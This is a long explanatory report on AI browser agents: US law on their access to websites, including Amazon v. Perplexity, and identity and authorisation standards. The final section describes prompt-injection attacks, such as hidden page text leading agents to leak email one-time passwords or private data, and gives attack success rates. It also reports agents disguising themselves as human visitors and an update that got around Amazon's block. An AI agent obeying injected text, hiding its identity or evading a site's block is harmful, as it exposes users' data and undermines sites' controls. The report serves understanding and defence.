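Terms of service are a contract between a site and its users. Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* restrict automated access in theirs. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, hiQ, which collected public profiles, largely defeated LinkedIn's claims under hacking law, but the courts accepted that LinkedIn could forbid the practice in its terms. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024) a court allowed a company to collect public data while logged out.

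Trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with someone's belongings, protects a site's servers. In 2000 a court used it to stop Bidder's Edge from crawling eBay, where its crawler produced about 1.5% of daily traffic. Three years later California's highest court limited the rule in *Intel v. Hamidi*. A former employee had sent mass emails to tens of thousands of Intel's staff, and Intel lost because the messages hadn't damaged or impaired its computers. An agent buying a single ticket doesn't damage or impair a site's servers either.

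The third route is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to protect government and financial computers and later extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. A company can sue under it if someone intentionally accessed its computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The same law makes such access a crime, so a broad reading could criminalise breaking a website's rules.

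| Legal route | What the site has to show | Difficulty with a user's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The defendant agreed to the terms and broke them | The traveller agreed to them, but the agent's maker may not have |
| Trespass | Harm to the site's computers | One agent does almost none |
| CFAA | Access without authorisation, and a loss of at least $5,000 | The traveller may be the one with access |

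### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer, looks much like Chrome and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity launched Comet on 9 July 2025 for subscribers who paid $200 a month and opened it to everyone that October, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

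Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow the company's agents in its store. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon then blocked Comet by its digital fingerprint, Perplexity released an update that got around the block, and Amazon formally demanded that it stop. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

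On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, which showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. Power sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable.

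The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended Chesney's order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, decided the case on the word "access". The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. The court then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers, and concluded that the customer enters Amazon's site with the Assistant's help. Only the browser on the customer's machine communicates with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers receive pictures of what that browser displays.

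Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts on its own, under instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity should be responsible for its actions. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details without Apple itself visiting the shop's website. Neither description fits well. Safari doesn't choose what to buy, and the customer doesn't approve each click the Assistant makes. Smith acknowledged that no earlier case was a close match. Smith was also cautious because, if Perplexity's access were a crime, customers who asked for it might be guilty of helping, and the court doubted that Congress had intended this.

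The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had warned that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, but a customer who chose to use it might not blame Amazon. On security, Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the reported risks. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon.

Civil liberties groups welcomed the ruling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* records that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. A commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), repeats a description of Chesney's order as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents.

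Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case continues, because the courts have so far decided only whether Perplexity must keep its agent off Amazon's site while the case is pending.

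On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse can't see passwords or payment details.

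### Whether the user's permission is enough

No American court has settled whether an agent needs the site's permission as well as the user's. Chesney thought it needed both. The Ninth Circuit didn't reach that question because it found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. It also didn't overrule *Power Ventures*, in which the users' consent did not protect the company once Facebook had objected.

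The result may depend on where the agent runs. If it runs in a browser on the traveller's laptop, its maker can cite the August ruling. If it runs in a cloud browser, the maker's machine contacts the ticket seller, which looks more like Power Ventures. A maker that kept sending cloud agents after the seller told it to stop would be taking a real legal risk. Smith limited the ruling to the facts presented and left open what would happen if Perplexity had more control over the Assistant.

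This distinction is odd because the traveller gives the same instruction and gets the same ticket in both cases. The seller may also find the cloud agent easier to recognise, in which case the law would favour the design that gives the seller less information.

The ruling also did not weaken terms of service. In a footnote, the court wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its contract with users. Amazon can therefore forbid agents, block them and probably close the accounts of customers who keep using them. It is less clear whether Amazon can win damages from an agent's maker, since the maker may never have accepted the terms. Amazon could try to show that the maker induced customers to break them, and the court expressly left such claims undecided.

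The user's permission may protect an agent's maker from liability under hacking law, but it doesn't oblige the site to serve the agent. US Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would change that by creating a right of access.

### An argument for letting agents in

Pattison and colleagues think users should have such a right, within limits. They wrote before the August ruling, and one of them works for the AI company Imbue. They base their argument on three principles.

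The first is **delegation**. If the traveller may use the seller's site, the traveller should normally be able to send an agent instead. The agent exercises the traveller's right, not its own, much as a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's. A site may stop a subscriber from lending a password to a friend, because the friend might otherwise have paid, but an agent would never have bought its own subscription, so the site doesn't lose a customer. The agent must also stay within the traveller's instructions, which it would exceed if it collected training data for its maker while booking the train.

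Agents and sites should both be transparent. An agent should identify itself and show that somebody authorised it, though it need not name its user if people can read the site anonymously. A site should publish which agents it blocks and why. Otherwise, users may blame an agent for failures that the site caused on purpose.

Under **proportional restriction**, a site may restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and must choose the mildest measure that works. Evidence of harm can come from actual incidents or safety tests. A site could not restrict agents to protect its competitive position.

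Amazon and Perplexity would both have broken these principles. Perplexity chose not to send Amazon the line of text that signals an agent is active. Amazon, which sells its own AI shopping tools, refused Perplexity's outright, on evidence that the appeals court later found weak. Perplexity claims Amazon's real motive was to protect its advertising and its prompts to buy more. If that is true, a total ban would fail the test even if some limits on the Assistant were justified.

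### Cost, fraud, advertising and spaces for people

Sites most often object to the cost of serving agents. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may load twenty times as many pages as a person would. That figure is hearsay, but if it were right and one visitor in twenty were such an agent, agents would account for about half of all page loads. Most of the current load comes from other sources. On Cloudflare's network, training crawlers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025.

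The cost of serving agents therefore justifies limiting how fast they send requests, as the ticket seller's file does, but rarely justifies a ban. Choosing the mildest measure takes work, though. Amazon can afford engineers to separate agents from crawlers, while a village theatre may have only one switch that blocks all bots. Justifying every refusal would also be a heavy burden for the theatre's volunteer. A legal duty to justify refusals makes sense for the largest platforms but much less for everyone else.

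**Fraud** is a stronger reason to refuse agents, because the seller may not be able to tell a thief with a stolen password from an agent with the customer's consent. Pattison and colleagues accept fraud prevention as a legitimate ground for refusal and argue that agents should have to identify themselves. That helps with honest agents, but the seller would still need to treat unidentified ones as suspect, which the principles allow.

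The delegation principle works less well for scarce goods. Suppose a concert hall lets each person buy four tickets, and the sale is fair partly because everyone has to click through the same slow pages. If people may send agents, the seats go to whoever has the fastest one, and the limit no longer keeps the sale fair even though nobody has exceeded it. Pattison and colleagues worry about richer people having better agents, but they treat this as a general problem of inequality. It is also a problem for their first principle, which assumes that a right means the same thing when software exercises it. The concert hall could hold a lottery instead, and where it can't, it has a good reason to insist on human buyers.

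Pattison and colleagues are least convincing on advertising income. An agent that reads a newspaper's website for someone may never display the adverts. They compare this with ad blockers, which are legal, and conclude that lost advertising may not justify a ban. But although readers may legally block adverts, the newspaper doesn't have to serve readers who do, and many sites ask them to switch the blocker off or leave.

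The loss could also be much larger than the loss from ad blockers. Bandara and colleagues cite a study in which the share of searchers who clicked the top result fell from 27% to 11% where AI summaries appeared. The study measured the effect of summaries, not agents, but it suggests how quickly sites can lose readers. Pattison and colleagues hope that licences and small automatic payments will replace adverts, and they would allow restrictions based on cost until then. By that view, a newspaper could turn agents away or charge them. Amazon is different because it still makes a sale when an agent buys something. Even Marro and colleagues, who want sites to welcome agents, think their file suits shops and booking services better than sites that depend on advertising.

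Some spaces are meant for people. In March 2026 an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteers noticed, the agent confirmed it was an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. One such agent is a nuisance, but hundreds could take up all the volunteers' time. Pattison and colleagues agree with the ban and would also let support groups keep agents out, but they call these cases exceptional and want a concrete justification for each.

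A support group's purpose is reason enough to refuse agents, and the group shouldn't have to wait for an incident to prove the need. People who discuss a bereavement online have an obvious interest in knowing that the replies come from other people. A more useful distinction is between reading and posting. An agent that looks up the time of the next meeting disturbs nobody, and a permission file can allow it to read while forbidding it to post.

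Most of these answers depend on the site being able to tell what kind of visitor it has, which gives agent makers an awkward choice. Amazon objected that neither Comet nor Muse identified itself as an agent, but agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block. If the law required agents to identify themselves and left sites free to refuse them for any reason, those that complied would be the first to lose access. Agent makers have little reason to accept a duty to identify their agents unless large sites also accept limits on when they can refuse them.

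## Proving which agent is calling and on whose behalf

A ticket seller that wants to admit honest agents needs to know which company runs each agent, which customer sent it and what the customer allowed it to do. Agents can show which company runs them by signing their requests with Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare, Google and OpenAI already use it, although the IETF hasn't finished the standard. Access tokens and signed payment authorisations can identify the customer and show what the customer allowed, but no finished standard combines all three kinds of proof. The companies best placed to check these proofs can also decide which agents to admit.

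### Three claims that can fail separately

An agent that asks to book the traveller's ticket may really come from the company at agent.example and still be working for a thief who has stolen the traveller's password. Or the traveller may have sent it, but a prompt injection has made it choose a £90 first-class seat. The seller therefore needs separate evidence that the agent comes from that company, that the traveller sent it, and that the traveller authorised this purchase.

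| Claim | Evidence | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| This is agent.example's agent | A signature on the request | The agent's maker |
| This customer sent it | An access token | The ticket seller, after the customer logs in |
| It may spend up to £60 on one ticket | A signed payment authorisation | The customer |

### How Web Bot Auth works

Most sites still recognise bots by the name they give or by their network address. Any program can copy a name, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to one customer after another. Web Bot Auth replaces both with a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works like this for the ticket purchase:

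1. The agent's maker creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes in a file at a fixed place on agent.example.
2. Before the agent requests a page, its software lists the parts of the request that it will sign. The list must include the seller's web address and the address where the maker publishes its keys.
3. The software signs the list with the private key, along with the time and an expiry time. It adds three lines to the request: where to find the public key, what it signed, and the signature.
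4. The seller's server, or the content delivery network in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key for later visits.
5. If the check succeeds, the seller can log the visit under agent.example, and then admit the agent, slow it down or refuse it.

The protection depends on how much the agent signs. If it signs only the seller's address, anyone who intercepts the request can reuse the signature for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused signatures. An agent can also sign the address of the page it wants, which makes a copied signature much less useful.

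Even then, the signature doesn't cover the contents of a form unless the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from those contents. The digest is optional in the draft because most bots only fetch pages. An agent that books tickets should always include one, since the form contains the passenger's name and the chosen train.

Stolen keys are a weakness too. The agent's maker can delete a stolen key from its file but cannot alert the sites that kept a copy. If those sites refresh their copies once a day, a thief could keep impersonating the agent for up to a day.

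### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with a private key belonging to agent.example signed those parts of the request. It isn't evidence that the company is honest or that a customer authorised the visit. A ticket reseller could register cheap-seats.example, sign every request correctly, and move to a new domain when the seller blocks it. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the system for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

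Two companies can sign the same request. If the traveller's agent uses another company's cloud browser, the agent can sign first and the browser second. The seller then knows that the browser passed on a request carrying the agent's signature, but has no proof that the agent allowed the browser to act for it.

Agents that run inside the traveller's own browser are harder to authenticate. The agent's maker can't safely put one private key on millions of laptops, because somebody would extract it. A separate key for each laptop would avoid that problem but give every site a permanent way to recognise the traveller, which is why Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to individual people. The maker could instead keep the key on its own server and sign requests there, but this would reveal to the maker which pages the traveller visits.

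Most visitors will have no signature. According to the draft, a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the visitor is a person, a bot or someone trying to hide. Sites that want to detect unsigned agents will still have to rely on fingerprinting.

### An unfinished standard already in use

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and began accepting signatures that July, the same day it started testing a way to charge crawlers for pages. The IETF approved a working group in October. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group planned to send its main specifications for approval in April 2026.

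According to the IETF (2025) minutes of the group's first meeting after that approval, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the documents and wanted the group to define the problem first. Campbell thought client certificates would require fewer resources. Jonathan Hoyland pointed out that anyone could post someone else's public key on their own site. The current draft requires agents to sign the address of their key file, so a copied public key isn't enough to claim another agent's requests.

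The group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, nearly five months after it was supposed to have finished. By then several companies had built products on it. Rijo lists these among others:

| Company | What it does with signatures |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Checks them across its network, for operators that have registered their keys |
| OpenAI | Signs requests from ChatGPT's agent |
| Google | Signs some requests from its agent, as an experiment |
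| Amazon | Signs traffic from its cloud browser with one key for the whole service |
| Visa and Mastercard | Built their schemes for shopping agents on the same technique |

Google advises sites to keep checking network addresses and to treat signatures as extra evidence. Amazon uses a single key to sign requests from all the businesses that rent its cloud browser, so a site can't tell them apart by signature. Amazon plans to give each customer its own key.

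These companies are not typical. The 2025 AI Agent Index, in which university researchers examined 30 prominent agents, found no documentation that 21 of them disclosed by default that they were AI. At least six used browser names and network addresses that made them look like human visitors. The index relied largely on what companies had published, so some agents may disclose more than it shows. It also predates Google's signatures, which began in 2026. Still, it suggests that a seller that admitted only signed agents would turn away most of these agents, including many that customers had properly authorised.

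### Access tokens show who sent the agent

Many people already use OAuth, an IETF standard, when they let one app use their account on another. It gives the app a token, a string of characters that stands for limited permission, so that the app never learns the password. For the train ticket, the steps would be:

1. The agent sends the traveller to the seller's own login page.
2. The seller asks the traveller to approve a particular request, such as "search for trains and make one booking".
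3. The traveller agrees, and the seller gives the agent a token.
4. The agent sends the token with each request, and the seller checks what it permits.
5. The traveller can cancel the permission in their account settings, and the seller stops accepting the token.

This is much safer than lending the agent a logged-in browser, which lets it do everything the traveller can do on the site. The seller can tell the agent's actions from the traveller's, and the traveller can revoke the agent's access without changing a password. Basic OAuth permissions tend to be broad, such as "make bookings", but an extension lets an agent request permission for something as specific as one booking under £60.

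The main difficulty is that each seller has to build this. Developers also usually have to register each app with an OAuth site beforehand, which is impractical for an agent that may visit thousands of sites. A newer IETF draft lets the app publish its details at a web address instead, so the seller can look them up when the agent first arrives.

Tokens also get harder to manage when several programs share a task. The traveller's agent might pass the booking to a travel company's agent, which calls a payment service. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) reports that companies now keep lists of permitted agents by hand, accept unsigned credentials, and have no clear record of who is accountable. The foundation, which develops login standards on top of OAuth, argues that these workarounds fail once agents work across organisations.

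It recommends "transaction tokens", which carry the details of one request from program to program, so that the payment service can see what the traveller originally asked for. It also recommends ways for one organisation to accept another's proof of which program is calling. But it warns that developers will cut corners if the security rules are too burdensome. A small ticket seller may find it easier to let agents use ordinary logins than to run its own token system.

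### Signing a spending limit

An access token covers only one seller, but the traveller wants the cheapest ticket from any seller. Their bank also needs to know about the £60 limit. The agent can send a signed payment authorisation with the order, so that the seller, the card network and the bank can all check it.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, developed passkeys, which replace passwords with a private key that the user unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wants to use the same technology for agents. In *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026), he lists three requirements: proof of which agent is acting, limits set by the person it acts for, and a way to trace its actions to that person, who can withdraw permission at any time. He points to Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent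 as contributions towards meeting these requirements.

In such a system, the traveller's phone would show the terms before the agent started: one ticket from Leeds to London on Friday morning, at most £60, valid until Thursday midnight. The traveller approves with a fingerprint, and the phone signs the terms. The agent finds a £54 ticket and sends the seller's offer with the signed terms. The bank compares the two and pays. If a hijacked agent tried to buy a £90 ticket, the bank would refuse because the price is over the limit, and the agent can't change the terms without making the signature invalid.

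Google's protocol calls these signed records "mandates". A customer who is watching can sign the exact order, while one who leaves the agent to work alone signs limits beforehand. Signing the exact order is safer but gives up much of the convenience of having an agent.

Checking each payment against the £60 limit isn't enough, because the agent could buy a £54 ticket from each of two sellers. Somebody has to record that the agent has already used the authorisation. The traveller's bank is the obvious choice because it approves every payment from the card, whereas neither seller knows about the other's sale.

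The same is true if the traveller changes their mind. They can't recall a signed message that the agent may already have sent to five sellers, but they can tell the bank to refuse it, provided that instruction reaches the bank before the payment does. Withdrawing the agent's authority after it has bought the ticket doesn't bring the money back, so the traveller depends on the seller's refund rules. A short expiry time on the signed message would limit the damage, as it does for web certificates.

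The authorisation also protects the traveller only as far as its terms do. The bank can check "at most £60", but it can't check "the cheapest", because it doesn't know which other trains were available. If a hostile page led the agent to pay £59 when a £31 ticket was on sale, every signature would still be valid. And the traveller may approve the terms on their phone without reading them, as people do with cookie banners.

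Card companies have started using parts of this technology. Rijo reports that Mastercard and Rabobank completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. Shikiar, who heads FIDO, concedes that companies still hesitate when the stakes are high. He has an interest in presenting open standards as the remedy, but he is right that a bank can't tell an authorised purchase from a hijacked one if it sees only a card number.

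### Who is writing what

The groups working on identity mostly have separate tasks.

| Question | Who is working on it |
|---|---|
| Which company's agent is visiting this site? | IETF's Web Bot Auth group |
| What has the user let this software do? | IETF's OAuth group and the OpenID Foundation |
| Which program is calling another program? | IETF's workload identity group, known as WIMSE |
| What did the customer agree to pay? | FIDO Alliance, Google, Visa and Mastercard |
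| Where can a site find an agent's keys and details? | Authors of a draft registry for Web Bot Auth |

A "workload" is a program running on a company's servers. WIMSE's work matters when the traveller's agent hands part of the job to other programs, which must then prove their identities to each other. This work overlaps with OAuth, and charter text for the IETF's OAuth group calls for coordination with WIMSE on tokens that pass through several programs.

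Agent discovery, meaning how software finds an agent and learns what it can do, also overlaps with identity, and Flanagan has written about two groups that deal with it. For Web Bot Auth, Cloudflare and Amazon proposed a registry that sites could use to locate the keys of agents they had not encountered before. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes these agents with the same vocabulary that OAuth uses for apps. This is sensible because an agent's maker could then publish one description for both systems.

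The largest gap is that the agent's signature and the user's token aren't necessarily linked. The Web Bot Auth group's charter excludes user authentication, and Meunier and Major leave delegation to a later document. A seller might receive a valid signature from agent.example and a valid token from the traveller's account. The seller would still need to check that it had issued the token to agent.example rather than to another agent that leaked it. OAuth can tie a token to a key, but Web Bot Auth doesn't require the agent to use that key or otherwise link its signature to the token.

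Withdrawing an agent's permission is just as fragmented. If the traveller cancels the agent's access in their ticket account, their bank may still honour the payment authorisation. If they cancel the payment authorisation at the bank, the agent may still be able to change their existing bookings. None of these groups has a finished way to send one cancellation to every company involved.

A related problem is that many customers share one agent, and Cloudflare has a partial answer. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled identifier that lets a site act against one account behind an agent. A ticket seller could block a customer who hoards tickets and keep serving the agent's other customers. The hash would need to be different on each site, because if an agent sent the same one everywhere, ticket sellers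 and advertisers could use it to follow the customer around the web, much as they do with third-party cookies.

A new coalition plans to take this work to the IETF, but Rijo reports that its members are unnamed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it includes any site owners or privacy groups.

### Networks that can refuse an agent

Signatures alone don't make agents behave. A content delivery network can add a penalty by blocking a badly behaved agent from every site it protects. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced that the company would keep checking whether the bots it has verified obey robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them to. This would meet the last two of the four conditions, detecting violations and penalizing them, which robots.txt has never met by itself.

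It also gives Cloudflare a lot of power. One of its engineers wrote the first draft of Web Bot Auth and remains an author. Cloudflare also keeps the list of verified bots and judges their behaviour. *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes Cloudflare's tools for site owners to decide who gets in and charge for access, and *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) describes how Cloudflare extends such controls to personal agents. If Cloudflare rules against an agent, its maker could lose access to a large part of the web, even if the maker disagrees with the verdict.

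The site owner can change Cloudflare's default settings, so the decision is formally the owner's. But the village theatre's volunteer will probably never open the settings page, so in practice Cloudflare will decide for the theatre.

Card networks can enforce rules even more firmly. A ticket seller can change its content delivery network, but it can hardly stop accepting Visa and Mastercard. Card networks also have established dispute procedures and a direct financial reason to stop fraud. If Visa and Mastercard both refused to recognise a new agent, its maker would struggle to sell it to anyone who wanted to shop with it. Their power is narrower, though, because they can't control an agent that only reads the seller's timetable.

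In July 2026 the trade association TechNet, whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, objected to rules made this way. In a letter to the US Commerce Secretary, TechNet (2026) warned that some "infrastructure intermediaries" were already enforcing their own classifications of agents and blocking them by default. It wanted standards based on broad agreement rather than "the priorities of any single company or infrastructure intermediary". The description fits Cloudflare, though the letter names no company.

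TechNet asked the department to hold a workshop through NIST and to urge companies not to adopt conflicting approaches in the meantime. It also warned that if American agents identify themselves and sites then block them, users may switch to agents that hide their identity.

That last warning is sound, because agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block. The proposed restraint is harder to accept, because TechNet's members make many of the agents that sites want to control and would benefit if networks stopped blocking during the talks. The Do Not Track talks lasted for years while companies went on tracking people. Sites shouldn't have to admit agents while they wait for everyone to agree. Networks could instead publish their criteria, give reasons when they refuse an agent, and let its maker appeal to someone independent of the network.

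### Small developers and anonymous agents

Many people at the IETF worry more about a web where every bot needs a recognised identity than about Cloudflare's present list. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) describes the dispute. If sites come to expect signatures from known companies, new agents will find it hard to get in, and the market may concentrate in a few firms. Finer control over bots would also give sites more power over how people read their pages, including people who use accessibility tools. At the November 2025 meeting, someone argued that the technical demands would favour companies that already have ample resources.

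The present system is hard on small developers too. A student who rents a cloud server may inherit a network address that sites blocked, without explanation, because of its previous user. If the student changes servers, any good reputation stays with the old address. A signature would let the student keep that reputation, and the student would need little more than a web address and some free software to use one. Nottingham also notes that some bots belong to companies far more powerful than the sites they visit, so it isn't clear that loosening controls on bots would help the less powerful party.

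These replies address the burden of signing, but sites would still recognize OpenAI and not the student. Meunier and Major let each site decide how to treat unsigned and unfamiliar agents, so the protocol can't guarantee newcomers a chance.

Signatures can also expose the person behind a small agent. Millions of people share ChatGPT's signature, so it doesn't identify any one of them. But if a student is the only user of an agent at her own web address, every site she sends it to can recognise her.

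*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way round both problems. The student registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that she meets its published policy, such as owning a web address or paying $100. The anchor then gives her agent an endorsement. When the agent first visits the ticket seller, it proves mathematically that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one. In return it gets a credential for a set number of requests. The seller learns that one of the anchor's approved agents is visiting, but not which, and it can't link one visit to the next.

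The agent can use its endorsement only once per site in a given period, so it can't keep collecting fresh credentials to get round the limit. That deals with overload, the most common complaint about bots. But the seller can no longer block or audit a particular agent. If one of an anchor's 5,000 agents starts testing stolen passwords, the seller can't use the credential to single it out and may have to refuse all 5,000. A dishonest operator could also register many times if registration is cheap.

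The proposal is at an early stage and, by its own account, hasn't had much security analysis. But the IETF (2026) agenda for a July meeting gave it 40 minutes, the same as the signature draft. Montti (2026), in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, reported that Google, Shopify and browser makers were backing PACT, a related private-token protocol for trust in agents on Cloudflare's network.

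The ticket seller could use both methods. Anonymous credentials are enough for the timetable, where the seller mainly needs to prevent overload. At checkout, the seller will learn the traveller's name and card details anyway, so it can reasonably ask the agent's maker to identify itself, as long as the signature doesn't reveal which other sites the traveller has visited.

Anonymous credentials would still leave someone in charge of admission. Rescorla and Barnes think small sites couldn't run their own anchors, because bot operators wouldn't bother to register with them. A large content delivery network could, since one registration would open many sites. The student's agent would then be anonymous to the ticket seller, but the network would still decide whether she got a credential.

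## Limiting what an agent does once it is on a page

An agent with a valid signature and the traveller's permission can still leak data or buy the wrong ticket if a page contains text meant to mislead it. Browsers isolate websites from each other, but an agent reads many sites and can carry data from one to another. In tests published in October 2026, attackers who could keep revising their text succeeded on 31–95% of tasks, depending on the agent. Ordinary software can enforce some limits, such as a pause before payment, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore hostile text. The W3C is preparing a working group on web agents, while Google, OpenAI and others are already releasing new ways for agents to use websites.

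### How an agent gets round the same-origin rule

Suppose the traveller has webmail open in one tab and the ticket seller's site in another. Both pages run scripts, and the same-origin policy stops the seller's script from reading the traveller's email. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port number in a web address, and a script from one origin can't read data that belongs to another. All three parts must match exactly, so `https://tickets.example` and `https://www.tickets.example` are different origins.

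The policy restricts scripts but not people. The traveller may copy a railcard number from an email into the seller's form, because they have chosen to move it. An agent is software, but it reads pages and types into them as a person would, so the browser lets it do the same. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, describe how this can go wrong:

1. The traveller asks the agent to find the railcard number in their email. The number stays in the agent's history of the session.
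2. The traveller then asks it to reply to a question on a travel forum, where an attacker has posted a comment that reads like an instruction to include the number.
3. The agent mistakes the comment for part of its task and posts the number in public.

No script has read another site's data, so the browser has nothing to block. Le Hegaret compares prompt injection to cross-site scripting, an older attack in which someone plants a malicious script in a legitimate site's page. Prompt injection needs only ordinary text.

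*Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an attack that the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, demonstrated on Perplexity's Comet. The team hid instructions in a page, for example as white text on a white background. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet fetched one-time passwords from the user's email.

Data can also leak without an attacker. Wang and colleagues embedded one site's page in a frame on another site and had the user ask the agent to summarize everything visible and post the summary in a text box. The open-source browser BrowserOS copied the embedded site's private data into the box every time. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other, with no attack on either, the researchers saw no such leaks.

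### How often attacks succeed

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Automatic filters had selected about 1.09 million different pages, most of them because they looked suspicious. Three AI models then judged each page twice, and 58,036 pages (5.3% of the filtered pages) received at least four votes out of six for containing a real injection. The share across the whole web must be far lower.

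They then tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks in a sealed environment with invented private data. The injections, copied exactly as attackers had written them, achieved the attacker's goal in 0.49–4.00% of tasks. An automatic attacker then used each failed attempt to rewrite the text and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted best, but the attacker still succeeded in the end on 30.66% of its tasks. For GPT-5.5 the figure was 65.23%, and for each of the remaining five agents it was between 78.81% and 95.41%.

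These higher figures count a task as lost if any of the attempts worked, so they don't measure the risk of a single visit. But a real attacker can also test attacks on a copy of a public agent and publish only the version that works. Success fell to 7.90% against Sonnet 5 and 28.52% against GPT-5.5 when the attack had to change something, such as a file or a message, instead of just altering the agent's answer. Chen and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attack on the newest models in their study, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may resist it better.

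Saban (2026) reports more reassuring results for fixed attacks in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*. In multi-step web tasks, none of 140 attempts with hand-written templates succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though with so few attempts the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Changing the protective instructions in the prompt made no difference, so the resistance must come from the models' training. That resistance didn't carry over to coding, where hand-written attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100% of the time.

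Wang and colleagues got much worse results from some of the same models. They built fake shops, banks and mailboxes that held invented private data, then sent the agent from these to a fake social site or form that contained an injection. They counted a run as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

| Test | Attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Saban, two models | Hand-written templates | 0 of 140 |
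| Chen and colleagues, seven agents | Real injections, unchanged | 0.49–4.00% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, the same agents | The same injections, revised up to 64 times | 30.66–95.41% of tasks |
| Wang and colleagues, Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hand-written to suit each page | 92 of 150 (61%) |
| Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Atlas with GPT-5.5 | Hand-written to suit each page | 99 of 150 (66%) |

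The difference probably depends on how well the attack fits the page. Wang and colleagues wrote their attacks to look like a natural part of the site. The worst results came from imitation Google Forms, where the attacker owned the whole form. Forms normally ask for personal details, so a request for them doesn't look out of place. Atlas leaked the data there in 29 of 30 runs. With BrowserOS and GPT-5.4, the leak rate on Google Forms was 81–100%, depending on the kind of private data, compared with 3–42% on Reddit.

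So a low score on a fixed list of attacks says little about an attacker who adapts.

### Filters that look for hostile text

One defence is to have a second program check each page before the agent reads it. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models in this role. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general-purpose models, but it wrongly flagged 14–15% of harmless pages. If one page in a thousand contained an injection, the model would raise about 140 false alarms for every real attack. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4–5% of harmless pages but missed more attacks.

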